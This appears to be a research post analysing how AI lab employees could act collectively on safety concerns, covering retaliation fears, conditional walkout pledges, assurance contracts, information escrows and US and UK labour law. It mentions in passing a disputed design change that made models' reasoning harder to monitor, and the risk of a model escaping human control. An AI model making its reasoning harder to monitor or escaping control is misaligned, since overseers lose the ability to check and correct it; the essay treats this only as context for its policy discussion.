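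Earlier disputes may have made the fear more plausible. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* records that in 2024 OpenAI reportedly dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* cites a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed its plans for AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". These cases don't prove a pattern of retaliation. Safety staff often handle secrets and deal with outsiders, so some might break the rules even at a company that welcomed criticism. But an employee deciding whether to speak up may still reasonably worry that there is a pattern.

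Some evidence supports the other side. All three researchers had publicly expressed alarm before OpenAI dismissed them, and Korbak had written that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what the company did. OpenAI's research leaders said that "spirited and highly critical" debates happened there every day and that they "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. But as thezvi noted, OpenAI would have said it agreed whether or not it meant to follow them. An anonymous survey of safety staff would be better evidence than either side's assurances.

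### How fear changes a group's judgment

Fear of dismissal makes it harder to see how many people share a concern. Suppose sixteen of the researcher's twenty colleagues think a new design is dangerous, but each has only a one in four chance of saying so. On average four will speak up, the same number as if only four were worried and none were afraid. Neither management nor the worried employees can tell the two cases apart, so each worried employee may conclude that she is almost alone.

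Fear also reduces discussion before anyone acts. The 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says some of its signers feared retaliation "given the history of such cases across the industry". Someone with that fear may avoid asking a colleague to check an alarming test result, because the question would reveal her concern. Astral Codex Ten warns would-be whistleblowers that complaining internally first is a classic mistake, because the company can then easily guess who later blew the whistle. The advice is sensible for avoiding detection, but someone who follows it loses the chance to learn that she has misread the evidence.

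The people who still act may then be the least cautious. The table below shows the case where fifteen of the twenty are too afraid to vote or to act alone.

| Who decides | Harmful step (V* = −1) happens | Good step (V* = +1) happens |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty vote, ten approvals needed | 0.04% | over 99.9% |
| Only five dare to vote, ten approvals needed | never | never |
| The five act separately | 58% | over 99.9% |
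| The five act separately, each with an estimate 0.5 too high | 84% | over 99.9% |

The vote stops working because five people can't supply ten approvals. If they act separately instead, good steps still happen but harmful ones become common. The last row covers the possibility that people who aren't afraid of being dismissed are also overconfident.

Fear can reduce the danger if it deters employees from leaking more than it deters them from speaking up. The fears Korbak describes are about talking to auditors and raising concerns, the activities most likely to correct a mistake before it becomes public. Someone who sends documents anonymously may feel safer than someone who speaks openly in a meeting.

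Vague rules make this worse, because employees who don't know what is forbidden may avoid anything that resembles it. Clear written rules could deter people from giving secrets to reporters without deterring them from talking to METR. They would also make it easier to judge whether a dismissal was fair, although an employee's legal remedies depend on more than company policy.

Staff who have just resigned may do much of the public talking because they no longer fear dismissal. But they can't see new evidence or ask colleagues about it in a meeting. Hubinger and Marks were useful witnesses partly because they still worked at Anthropic and could contradict Coxon if he had misdescribed the company.

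### Later in the autumn

OpenAI's work with outside evaluators continued after the dismissals, which the three researchers had feared would end it. Later in October the company said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Wang was still worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If she is right, evaluators could work inside OpenAI and still not learn what its staff know.

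By November some organisers were exploring whether US labour law could protect employees who act together, according to Astral Codex Ten. Unlike the employees at DeepMind, they did not expect to seek formal recognition as a union. Alexander thought staff should move quickly, because much of their bargaining power comes from being hard to replace, and automated AI research might start to change that as soon as 2027.

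Others wanted employees to speak out without waiting for an organisation. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argued late in the year that staff should object "loudly and clearly" and sometimes quit and go public. He thought companies feared losing talented people who came to see them as the villains. He also thought governments might act too slowly to prevent harm.

One of his examples was a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had been quietly circulating. By his account, the bill would let the government halt an AI company's training run only if it proved to a single federal court that there was an imminent risk, and the order would expire after 45 days. Hundreds of Anthropic employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", so they had an obvious reason to ask whether this limited power was what they had meant. They could discuss the leaked draft without revealing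 a secret, and compare their objections before deciding whether to make them public.

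## Pledges that take effect only when enough colleagues join

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only once a stated number of others have made the same promise, so nobody has to go first. It could help worried colleagues find one another even when each is afraid to speak up. Several people have proposed such pledges for AI labs, but nobody appears to have opened one for signatures as of early December 2026.

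### A pledge to stop work at every lab

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, contains the most detailed proposal. Each signer would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab also signed. The post leaves K and N open and tentatively names seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

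Signers could take unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. All three are easier to reverse than the mass resignation that OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023. The idea came partly from synthetic biology, where researchers voluntarily stopped work towards mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

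The organisers would first survey lab employees on whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them. Earlier surveys of AI researchers covered their beliefs about the risks, but not what they would do about them. The new survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner.

If the survey found enough support, the organisers would build a secure website. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, and the site would keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. It would publish a running count for each lab without naming the lab, such as 27 signers at one, 98 at another and 125 at a third. Signers could then tell when the walkout was close, and the public could see how many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice.

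People could withdraw if their circumstances changed, and would have to if they left their lab. This makes signing safer but the count less reliable, because some people may sign while a walkout seems remote, then withdraw as the number approaches N. The organisers could limit this by closing withdrawals at an announced point, except for people who had changed jobs, though this would probably put some people off signing.

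The post suggests that even a failed pledge could help, because evidence that researchers are reluctant to act would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself. But a low count could also mean that researchers weren't very worried or didn't trust the website, so governments might draw the opposite conclusion from the one the organisers wanted.

The hardest practical problem is verifying that a signer works at a lab. The obvious method is to email her work address, but her employer controls that account. The post's author has found no risk-free method.

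The post also lists reasons why people might refuse to sign. They could lose their jobs, and some can't afford months without pay. A researcher on an H-1B work visa would have 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor. Roughly two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, though some are now citizens or permanent residents. Staff at Chinese labs might face government scrutiny and penalties worse than dismissal. Others may doubt that a walkout would achieve anything. The author couldn't run the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to try.

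### How the least willing lab can block the plan

If a pledge requires N signers at every lab, the total number of signers hardly matters. Support can be spread unevenly across labs, as it was among the first day's signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Most people risked very little by signing that letter, so suppose that one in ten of its signers would also pledge to stop work.

| Employer | Signed the July letter on the first day | Would take the pledge, if one in ten did | Enough for N = 30? |
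|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 53 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 330 | 33 | Yes |
| Google | 191 | 19 | No |
| Meta | 62 | 6 | No |

Together these companies would supply 111 people, but the pledge would take effect only if N were six or lower. Another hundred signers at Anthropic would not raise that limit. If xAI supplied nobody, the pledge could never take effect, however low the organisers set N.

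The same problem appears if it is uncertain whether each lab will reach N. If each of the seven independently has a 90 percent chance, the chance that all seven do is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48 percent. If six labs each have a 95 percent chance and the last has only 10 percent, the plan succeeds about 7 percent of the time.

This is the spoiler case again, with labs in place of individuals. Employees at the lab that blocks the plan might support the walkout but be too afraid of their government to sign. A company could also protect itself and all its competitors from a walkout by frightening enough of its own staff out of signing.

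A looser rule would work more often. If any five of the seven labs were enough, the plan with six likely labs and one unlikely one would succeed 97 percent of the time. But then one or two labs might carry on while the others stopped.

A lab that doesn't join matters less if the pause is short. A commenter on the May post estimated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader. If the leading labs stopped completely for three months, a rival five months behind would still be two months behind when they resumed, but after a year-long stop it would be seven months ahead.

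These figures overstate the effect of a walkout, since the labs wouldn't stop completely. A hundred people would be under 2 percent of Anthropic's staff, based on its LinkedIn headcount. Unless the people who walked out included specialists the labs couldn't replace, the pledge could take effect at every lab and barely slow any of them down.

### Red-line resignation agreements

A different proposal ties the pledge to something the company does. Its author imagines a researcher who joins a company because of its safety commitments and tells her boss that she will quit if it starts racing. Later the company abandons the commitments. Her resignation alone is unlikely to change that decision, but if she stays and says she will leave next time, her boss has less reason to believe her.

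To give such threats more weight, many employees would sign the same public pledge to resign if the company crossed certain red lines. If 200 people each set slightly different conditions, they might leave one at a time over several years, whereas shared conditions should lead them to leave together. An outside party would hold the signatures and tell the employer how many there were, but not who had signed.

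Choosing the red lines is difficult. Few employees would give up millions of dollars in unvested shares over one worrying test result, so the company wouldn't believe a threat to resign over it. But if employees draw the line at an obvious catastrophe, their resignations will come too late to prevent it.

The company also has a reason to stay just within the pledge's wording. Suppose OpenAI employees had promised to resign if the company stopped its models from writing out their reasoning. The design change that alarmed the three researchers dismissed in autumn 2026 may have reduced how much reasoning the models wrote out, but it didn't eliminate it, so management could have truthfully said that the pledge's condition hadn't been met. Broader wording, such as "made its models substantially harder to monitor", would cover the change but make it easier to dispute whether the condition had been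 met.

Suppose employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to resign over a broken promise. thezvi judged that the companies gave outside evaluators only part of the access they had promised. Some signers would have thought it was time to resign and others would have wanted to wait, so someone would have had to settle the disagreement.

Colleagues who sign a red-line agreement have agreed on what they should do if a particular event happens, but they have not yet judged whether it has happened. They can discuss the policy calmly and well in advance, before a crisis or a large bonus affects their judgment, and hundreds of signatures may be good evidence that it is sensible. The signatures are no evidence about a later test result, however, because the result didn't exist when people signed.

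Under the proposal, the outside party could decide whether the company has crossed a line, though its author concedes that this may only hand the problem to someone else. This would prevent the most alarmed signer from deciding for everyone, but it would also make hundreds of resignations depend on one judgment. In the model used earlier, a single person wrongly approves a step worth −1 about 16 percent of the time, while a majority of five independent judges does so about 3 percent of the time. A panel would therefore be safer if its members had different sources of information and could see the evidence, which the company might refuse to show them.

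Alternatively, the signers could promise to hold a secret vote when someone claims that the company has crossed a line, and to accept the result. This would let them use what they had learned since signing, but it would also give management time to answer the claim or to offer the most valuable signers a reason to stay.

### Assurance contracts

Economists have studied promises like these mainly as a way to pay for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contribute. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to stop a flood. If too few people help, the river overflows and those who helped have wasted their work. The table shows what each choice is worth to one resident.

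| What the resident does | If the others don't help | If the others help |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 950 |
| Starts building | −100 | 900 |
| Signs up to build only if enough others do | 0 | 900 |

She may stay home because she fears losing 100 if she helps and nobody else does, or because she expects the others to build the dike without her, letting her free ride and gain an extra 50. An assurance contract addresses the first reason. The mayor asks volunteers to meet at the town hall, and work starts only if enough of them come to finish the dike.

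The mayor can also prevent free riding by starting work only if everyone agrees. If any resident stays at home, the dike isn't built, so signing is worthwhile if the rest sign. But a resident who thinks even one other person will refuse has no reason to walk to the town hall. If her neighbours reason the same way, nobody signs, because each expects someone else to refuse.

The May pledge is an assurance contract in which the public good is a slower race, and signers would lose pay and risk dismissal. It removes the danger of walking out alone, but an engineer can still hope that N other people will sign while she keeps her salary. However, Tabarrok points out that even people who would never free ride may refuse to waste effort on a lost cause. If many worried researchers are like this, assurance may be most of what they need.

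To overcome pessimism, Tabarrok proposes a dominant assurance contract, a conditional pledge that pays its signers if too few people sign. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example with ten people who would each gain $100 from something that costs $800. An organiser asks each person to promise $80. If all ten sign, they pay and the organiser provides it. If anyone refuses, the organiser pays $5 to everyone who signed.

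A person who expects someone else to refuse should sign, because she will get the $5 bonus at no cost. If she expects the other nine to sign, her signature decides the outcome, and she gains $20 by signing and nothing by refusing. So she should sign regardless of what she expects the others to do. In theory, all ten sign and the organiser never has to pay the bonus. According to Cato Unbound, Cason and Zubrickas (2017) tested such contracts in an experiment and found that they increased the provision of public goods.

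The argument requires that everyone's signature be necessary and that success be worth more to each signer than what she gives up for it. If not everyone's signature is needed, a person who expects enough others to sign does better by staying out. In Tabarrok's model, the project still goes ahead in that case, with exactly the required number of signers and everyone else free riding. The second condition is the one that causes problems for the idea at AI labs.

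### Would $500 persuade an engineer to sign?

One suggestion was to offer the engineers at the major labs a dominance assurance contract. If at least 90 percent of the engineers at each lab signed by the end of 2024, all the signers would quit. If not, each signer would receive $500.

The $500 bonus is tiny compared with what an engineer might lose. Suppose she has about $1.7 million in equity, as Daniel Kokotajlo thought he did, and fears that her employer might discover her signature and find a way to take the equity. If she thinks the chance of that is more than about one in 3,400, her expected loss is larger than the bonus.

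If the contract succeeds, she gets no bonus and has to quit. Suppose quitting would cost her $1 million and her own signature wouldn't affect the outcome. Signing for the money then makes sense only if she thinks the chance of success is below about one in 2,000. The bonus therefore attracts people who are sure the contract will fail, and their signatures are weak evidence of who would leave.

Tabarrok's analysis suggests that when success would leave signers worse off, the number of signatures settles at one below the threshold. With 1,000 engineers and a threshold of 900, 899 would sign, collect $449,500 between them and stay in their jobs. Real people couldn't coordinate so precisely, and if they miscounted, they might be committed to resigning.

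Visa holders would be in a worse position. If the contract succeeded, an engineer with 60 days to find a new sponsor would be competing for jobs with 90 percent of the engineers from every major lab, and they would all have just left the best-known employers in the field.

A 90 percent threshold is also far above what staff have reached at several labs at once. The July 2026 letter asked nobody to quit, yet the highest share of staff who signed at any company on the first day was about 10 percent. OpenAI's staff reached 97 percent in 2023, but Microsoft had offered them all jobs. This suggests that a sponsor would do better to reduce what staff lose by leaving than to pay a bonus if the pledge fails. However, replacing $1 million for each of 900 people would cost $900 million.

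The red-line proposal's author suggests a cheaper option, in which nonprofits employ visa holders who resign. The nonprofits would have to find real work for dozens of highly skilled people at short notice.

Even with better terms, a sponsor wouldn't know how much each engineer wanted the race to slow down. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts raise little money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. Suppose a hundred people each value something at between nothing and $1, with every amount equally likely and known only to that person. Together they would value it at about $50, but by Tabarrok's own formula even the best contract would earn its organiser only about $2 on average.

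Another objection raised when the suggestion appeared was that engineers at each lab may think their own company is more careful than its competitors, and that quitting would therefore hand the technology to worse people. Jacob Coxon said much the same about his colleagues at Anthropic. A contract that covers every lab answers this worry, because nobody has to leave unless people at the other labs leave too. But it also lets the staff who worry least about safety block everyone else.

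### Information escrows

Conditional pledges need someone to keep the names secret until enough people have signed. An information escrow does this by holding confidential statements and releasing them only when enough matching statements exist. The best-known example is Callisto, a nonprofit that helps victims of sexual assault find out whether the same person has harmed anyone else. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, describe how they redesigned it so that its own staff could not read the statements. The process works as follows:

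1. A user writes down what happened and enters something that identifies the assailant, such as a phone number or an email address.
2. Her browser exchanges scrambled data with a separate server and turns the identifier into a random-looking code. The server never learns the identifier, but the same identifier always produces the same code.
3. From the code, the browser works out a matching tag and the equation of a straight line. The height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is a secret key, and nobody can open her statement without it.
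4. The browser sends Callisto the locked statement, the tag and one point on the line. It encrypts the point so that only an outside lawyer working with Callisto can read it.
5. Callisto's database looks for identical tags. If it finds two, Callisto assigns each user a lawyer, who combines their two points, works out the line and recovers the key.
6. Each lawyer reads the statement and contacts the user to discuss her options. The lawyers introduce the users to each other if that seems appropriate.

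The security comes from geometry. Suppose the line is y = 3x + 7, so the key is 7. One user holds the point (2, 13) and another holds (5, 22). Infinitely many lines pass through either point, so one point reveals nothing about the key. With both, the lawyer can calculate that the slope is 9 divided by 3, or 3, and that the line crosses the vertical axis at 13 − 6 = 7. The real system works the same way with enormous numbers. To require more than two statements, the designers could use a curve that takes more points to determine.

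Users can change or delete their entries at any time. A match between two entries starts a conversation, and the users still decide for themselves whether to report anything.

The published evidence of Callisto's use comes from an older version for universities, in which college officials received the matched statements. Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report* says that users entered about 30 percent of completed records into the matching system. Of the records entered that year, 15 percent matched, compared with 10 percent of those entered since 2015. The New York Health Foundation, which funded some of the work, reports that in 2018–19 students created 280 records and submitted 87 for matching, but it doesn't say how many matched.

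These numbers show that an escrow can connect people who didn't know about each other, although most entries found no match. Callisto also reported that victims who visited its website were six times more likely than others to report their assault to their college or the police. But people who were already thinking about reporting had more reason to visit, so the website may not have caused the difference. Callisto still offers matching to people with a US university email address. In early 2026, its website included an account from a matched user who had wanted to report but "couldn't do it alone". It didn't include a recent match rate.

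An escrow can match reports about the same person by phone number, but two engineers at an AI lab may describe the same hidden danger in completely different words. An escrow for AI labs would therefore need a fixed list of models and types of concern for them to choose from. Conditional pledges are easier to match because everyone signs the same text.

Matching statements are also weaker evidence at a lab, because two engineers who report the same alarming test may both have been misled by a broken test, whereas two victims of the same man usually describe separate events. And two is a very low threshold. If all twenty of the researcher's colleagues used an escrow and each judged independently, there would be an 85 percent chance that at least two would wrongly report a harmful step worth −1 as a good one.

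Raising the threshold creates a different problem, because too few people may take part to reach it. If each of the twenty has a 10 percent chance of using the escrow, the chance that at least two do is 61 percent, but the chance that at least five do is 4 percent. It may therefore be best to use a low threshold as Callisto does, to put people in touch with a lawyer and each other. They could then check the evidence and find more colleagues before anyone took a drastic step.

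Employees would also need to trust whoever ran the escrow. *Finding Safety in Numbers* (2018) proposes sharing control among several independent parties, so that none can read the statements early on its own. Rajan and colleagues prefer a single organisation because they think a group is hard to hold accountable. *Cryptography for #MeToo* criticises earlier systems, including Callisto, for focusing on confidentiality. At a lab, a manager might file a false statement to find out who else had complained. Callisto relies on invitations and the lawyers' judgment to catch bad entries, and a lab escrow would need similar checks before it revealed one signer to another.

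### Alexander's case for agreements between employees of rival labs

In November 2026 Scott Alexander argued that employees at each AI company should form an informal organisation, which could begin with as few as two people, and make agreements with similar organisations at rival companies. This would be more flexible than a pledge with a fixed trigger. He thinks companies would negotiate even if no law required it, because the best researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are almost impossible to replace. He estimates that a dozen of them threatening to leave would be enough.

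In his main example, OpenAI's management orders researchers to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, the kind of design that was in dispute at the company, and says that Anthropic will build one first if they refuse. The employees' organisation at OpenAI could ask Anthropic's employees whether they would strike if their company did the same. If they said yes, both groups could refuse together, and neither company would need to fear that the other was getting ahead.

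Solving the labs' prisoner's dilemma requires a penalty for racing, and the threat of a strike could serve as one. Employees would be well placed to notice cheating because they build the models. But to report it, they would have to tell people at another company what their own company was building, and OpenAI's three dismissals show how dangerous even authorised conversations with outsiders can be.

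Alexander thinks such organisations would be useful even at a company whose employees trust its leaders. Executives find it hard to make believable promises because nobody inside the company can hold them to account. A staff organisation that would protest publicly over a broken promise could make their promises more believable. It could also demand that the company admit outside evaluators by a certain date or reveal how it allocates its computing power. It could campaign on the automation of AI research too, which threatens researchers' jobs and so might attract colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe.

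Some executives may welcome the pressure. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Sam Altman told an employee meeting in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. It also reported that the companies feared an agreement among themselves to pause could raise antitrust concerns. Alexander expects agreements between employees to attract less scrutiny, though whether they would is partly a legal question.

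Having a dozen researchers join a threat would do little to correct errors in their judgment, though, because they are a tiny share of a company of several thousand. They would be better protected against error if they first asked their colleagues to vote on the demand.

Like a red-line pledge, the agreement can fail because people change their minds. Anthropic's employees might sincerely promise in November to strike over a certain design, then decide the following June that their company's version was safe. OpenAI's employees, relying on that promise, would already have refused to build their own company's version.

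All these plans may become less effective over time, as Alexander recognises. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely argued in May 2026 that AI researchers are trying to automate their own work and will lose their bargaining power if they succeed. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers go on strike. If people do all the research, the lab loses about 30 percent of its output. If AI systems do two-thirds of it and keep running, the loss is about 10 percent. It could be even smaller if the remaining staff handed more of the work to AI.

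Waiting for a serious red line may weaken a pledge. The more dangerous the event that triggers it, the more capable the company's AI is likely to be by then, and the less the company may need the people threatening to leave. A commenter on the May pledge suggested that progress might also depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The post's author replied that the labs were generally thought to still need their researchers, but agreed that the opportunity might be closing.

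Resigning also uses up an employee's influence. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 staff would oppose a dangerous project, and 200 of them quit over an earlier dispute. The share of opponents falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent, and management may find the next dangerous project easier to approve. Strikes and refusals to do particular work avoid this loss as long as the company doesn't dismiss the participants. A threat to resign avoids it only if the company gives in.

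Finally, some labs may not join. Alexander accepts that Meta or DeepSeek could still build a design that OpenAI's and Anthropic's employees had refused to work on. He hopes an agreement between two leading labs would give the rest of the industry a standard to follow and governments a basis for rules, perhaps eventually for an international pause. That is plausible, but the employees would then depend on governments to restrain the labs that had not joined.

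No cross-company strike agreement appears to exist yet. The closest example to the organisations Alexander describes is the union drive at DeepMind's London office. Steinhorn reports that the organisers want a collective agreement to include the right to refuse unethical projects. An engineer could use this right regardless of how many colleagues joined in, but the project could continue if others were willing to work on it. A mistaken refusal would therefore usually do little harm, though a justified one might achieve little unless many others also refused.

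## What the law protects when employees act together

In the United States, whether an employer can lawfully dismiss an engineer for joining a strike or signing a pledge depends mostly on what she and her colleagues are asking for. In Britain, it also depends on whether a union has held a ballot. Protection under whistleblower laws depends on what an individual discloses and to whom, whether or not her colleagues agree.

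### Concerted activity in the United States

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act (reproduced by LaborLab, a workers' rights group) gives employees the right to unionise and to take part in other "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". Employees have this right even if they don't have a union.

The leading decision on unorganised walkouts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962). On a freezing morning in January 1959, the furnace failed in a Baltimore machine shop and seven workers went home. The company's president arrived at about 8:20 and had ordered their dismissal by 9:00, according to the official U.S. Supreme Court report. An appeals court sided with the company because the workers had made no demand before leaving. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, according to the labour law blog OnLabor. The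 Court also held that the workers didn't have to show that walking out was a reasonable response to the cold, so the National Labor Relations Act can protect a group that has misjudged the situation.

The National Labor Relations Act protects two or more workers who act together over their interests as employees, unless what they do is unlawful, violent or seriously disloyal. One person can be enough if she is trying to start group action, under the 1986 *Meyers Industries* ruling of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that concerted activity means two or more workers doing "anything vaguely labor-activism-shaped", which is right about the number but too broad about the activity.

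Employees who publicly attack their company's product risk being lawfully fired for disloyalty. In the *Jefferson Standard* case (1953), a television station fired technicians who had handed out leaflets criticising its programmes during a contract dispute. The leaflets didn't mention the dispute, and the Supreme Court let the dismissals stand. Employees who publish a letter calling their company's model dangerous could have the same problem unless they explain how the danger relates to their jobs.

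The Act also leaves out many senior people. It covers only "employees", and the Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Act* explains that supervisors don't count, whatever their job titles. Brightmine's *Determine Whether an Employee Is Protected Under the National Labor Relations Act* says that supervisors are people who use independent judgment in exercising certain powers over other employees, including hiring, promoting, disciplining and assigning them. Congress added the exclusion in 1947, soon after the Supreme Court allowed foremen to unionise. Supporters of the exclusion thought employers should be able to count on the loyalty of the people who run their workforce.

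The National Labor Relations Act protects employees but not supervisors. At an AI lab, a technical lead who reviews code and suggests experiments is probably an employee, while one who assigns staff and decides their bonuses is probably a supervisor. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who set company policy from the Act's protection. Alex Turner hoped that Jeff Dean could stop Google's Pentagon contract by threatening to resign, but the Act would almost certainly not have protected Dean. Labour law may therefore make it easiest for a lab to dismiss the people whose departure would hurt it most.

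### Strikers and their replacements

An employer can't dismiss people for a protected strike, but it can often fill their jobs. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Mackay Radio* (1938). According to the NLRB's guide to the right to strike, people who strike over pay or conditions remain employees. If the company has hired permanent replacements, the strikers have to wait for a suitable opening. They keep the right to return only if they have offered unconditionally to come back and haven't found equivalent work elsewhere.

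Alexander says companies can replace strikers and then fire them because their jobs are already filled. This overlooks the right of recall, although strikers don't receive a salary while they wait on a recall list. His argument that labs would struggle to replace many leading researchers at once is stronger.

Strikers are safer if they are protesting against an unfair labour practice, such as the dismissal of a colleague for organising. The employer can't permanently replace them. According to the NLRB's *Right to strike and picket*, it must take them back immediately even if the illegal practice was only part of their reason for striking. The National Law Review reports that the NLRB has also ruled, in *American Baptist Homes*, that hiring permanent replacements can be illegal if the employer has an illegal motive. New members of the NLRB often reverse earlier rulings, so strikers can't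 fully rely on this one.

How people strike also affects their protection. The U.S. Code counts a "concerted slowdown" as a strike, but the NLRB has long allowed employers to dismiss people for slowing down. In *Elk Lumber* (1950), it reasoned that employees can't stay at work, take their pay and decide for themselves how much to do. For this reason, the "research strike" that DeepMind staff discussed would probably be unprotected in California, as would one of the options in the May 2026 pledge, under which signers would come to work but do only safety research. American employees who walk out completely lose more wages but have a better legal position.

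### Three safety demands

Many of the demands that most worry management are about harm to the public, not to employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that "mutual aid or protection" covered employees distributing a newsletter about the minimum wage and a state labour law, even though their own employer controlled neither. But it added that some causes are too remotely connected to people's interests as employees for the Act to cover them.

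A demand for rules against retaliation easily meets this test, because it concerns when the company can punish or dismiss people. Staff could jointly ask for the first of the right-to-warn principles, or strike for it. But protection for the demand wouldn't extend to disclosing confidential test results, and a company could still discipline someone who disclosed them.

Whether the law protects a demand for more safety staff depends on the reason for the demand. If a team of six has been given the work of ten, its members can complain about their hours and workload. In a comparable case, *Misericordia Hospital* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld protection for a nurse who had helped write a report to an accreditation body that complained about short staffing, among other things. But in a 2004 case about a nursing home in Orchard Park, New York, the NLRB refused to protect two nurses who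 had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because it found that they were acting for the residents and not for themselves or their colleagues. A researcher who says only that the public deserves a larger safety team is closer to the Orchard Park nurses.

A demand to halt a training run is the hardest to defend as a demand about working conditions, because it concerns what the company makes. Alexander's best argument is that automated AI research threatens researchers' jobs. Employees have a plausible labour dispute if they ask for a halt until management agrees to protect those jobs. A demand based on the risk that the model might escape human control probably wouldn't qualify, unless employees can show a particular danger to people at work.

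The law can protect employees who walk out over danger inside their workplace. *Labor Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, describes workers in a factory's buffing room who walked out when a blower failed to clear the dust. The NLRB protected them even though their union had agreed not to strike. Alexander considers the argument that a catastrophe that destroyed the world would count as worsening conditions at AI companies, and concludes that it would probably fail because everyone else would suffer just as much.

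Employees can generally strike over a demand unrelated to their jobs without breaking the law, but the company could dismiss them for it. That may not frighten a dozen researchers whom rival labs want to hire. Dismissal is a much larger risk for junior engineers, and a strike of several hundred people would include many of them.

### Strikes at more than one company

Alexander's plan for OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff to jointly refuse to build a harder-to-monitor model involves two further areas of law.

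Section 8(b)(4) of the US National Labor Relations Act forbids secondary pressure, in which a union strikes or threatens one company to make it stop doing business with another. The ban applies even when the union's motives are political. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court ruled in *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982) that this was an illegal secondary boycott, because it hurt an importer and a shipping company that had no dispute with the union.

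In Alexander's example, each group would pressure its own employer over that employer's product. Neither would ask its employer to stop dealing with the other lab, so the ban on secondary pressure doesn't seem to apply. It could apply if staff at a cloud company struck to make the company stop renting computers to a lab. Calling the organisation a "research council" would not necessarily avoid the ban, since the Act's definition of a labour organisation includes informal committees that deal with employers over working conditions.

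Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle. Alexander is generally right that agreements between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that unions are exempt when they act in their own interest and don't combine with "non-labor groups". The U.S. Code's definition of a labour dispute also covers disputes between people who don't have an employer-employee relationship, so workers at two labs can support each other over their working conditions.

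But the exemption has limits that depend on what the employees agree on and who else takes part. Employees are in a stronger position if they agree on job protections than if they agree that neither lab should build a particular product. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), a New York electricians' union had combined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled that the union's participation did not exempt the businesses' cartel from antitrust law. If executives at OpenAI and Anthropic quietly encouraged their staff to agree on a slowdown that the companies couldn't agree on themselves, a court might treat it as a deal between the companies. Alexander admits that his example may be borderline legal and that the outcome could depend on how much it looked like a "nod-and-wink deal" between the two chief executives.

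He also says that any penalties would probably be weak. That is doubtful, because successful private antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and delaying a major AI model could be very expensive. No court appears to have ruled on a strike agreement like this one, so the legal risk to employees is hard to estimate. Formal recognition might help, since courts have created a further exemption for agreements reached through collective bargaining. That exemption is strongest for wages, hours and working conditions, and would offer much less support for a pause in AI research.

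### British law and military work

A union in Britain can ask an employer to recognise it voluntarily or apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, as described earlier for DeepMind. Stan wrote that the union must show majority support in the bargaining unit. It used to need both a majority of votes and the support of at least 40 percent of everyone in the unit, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 removed the 40 percent requirement. If the committee orders recognition, the employer must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. Negotiations cover other subjects, such as a policy on military contracts, only if both sides agree.

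A union can ballot its members for a strike at a company that refuses to recognise it, so the unions at DeepMind could call a strike before the planned recognition vote. They would need a majority of votes and have to give Google ten days' notice. For many years, at least half of the eligible members also had to vote. The 2025 Act ends this turnout rule on a date that ministers choose. An employee who strikes after a valid ballot has strong protection against dismissal, but a spontaneous walkout like the one in Baltimore would carry much more risk in Britain.

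The strike must also concern a trade dispute, which the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 defines as a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, duties, dismissal or discipline. The Act also removes protection from secondary action, so DeepMind's London staff could not lawfully strike just to support OpenAI employees.

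*BBC v Hearn* (1977) resembles the dispute over military AI. A broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup Final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute, because the union objected to where the broadcast was going and not to its members' terms of employment. Lord Denning suggested that the union might have had a trade dispute if it had asked for a term in its members' contracts letting them refuse such work. In *Universe Tankships* (1982), however, Lord Cross warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute simply by demanding a new contract term.

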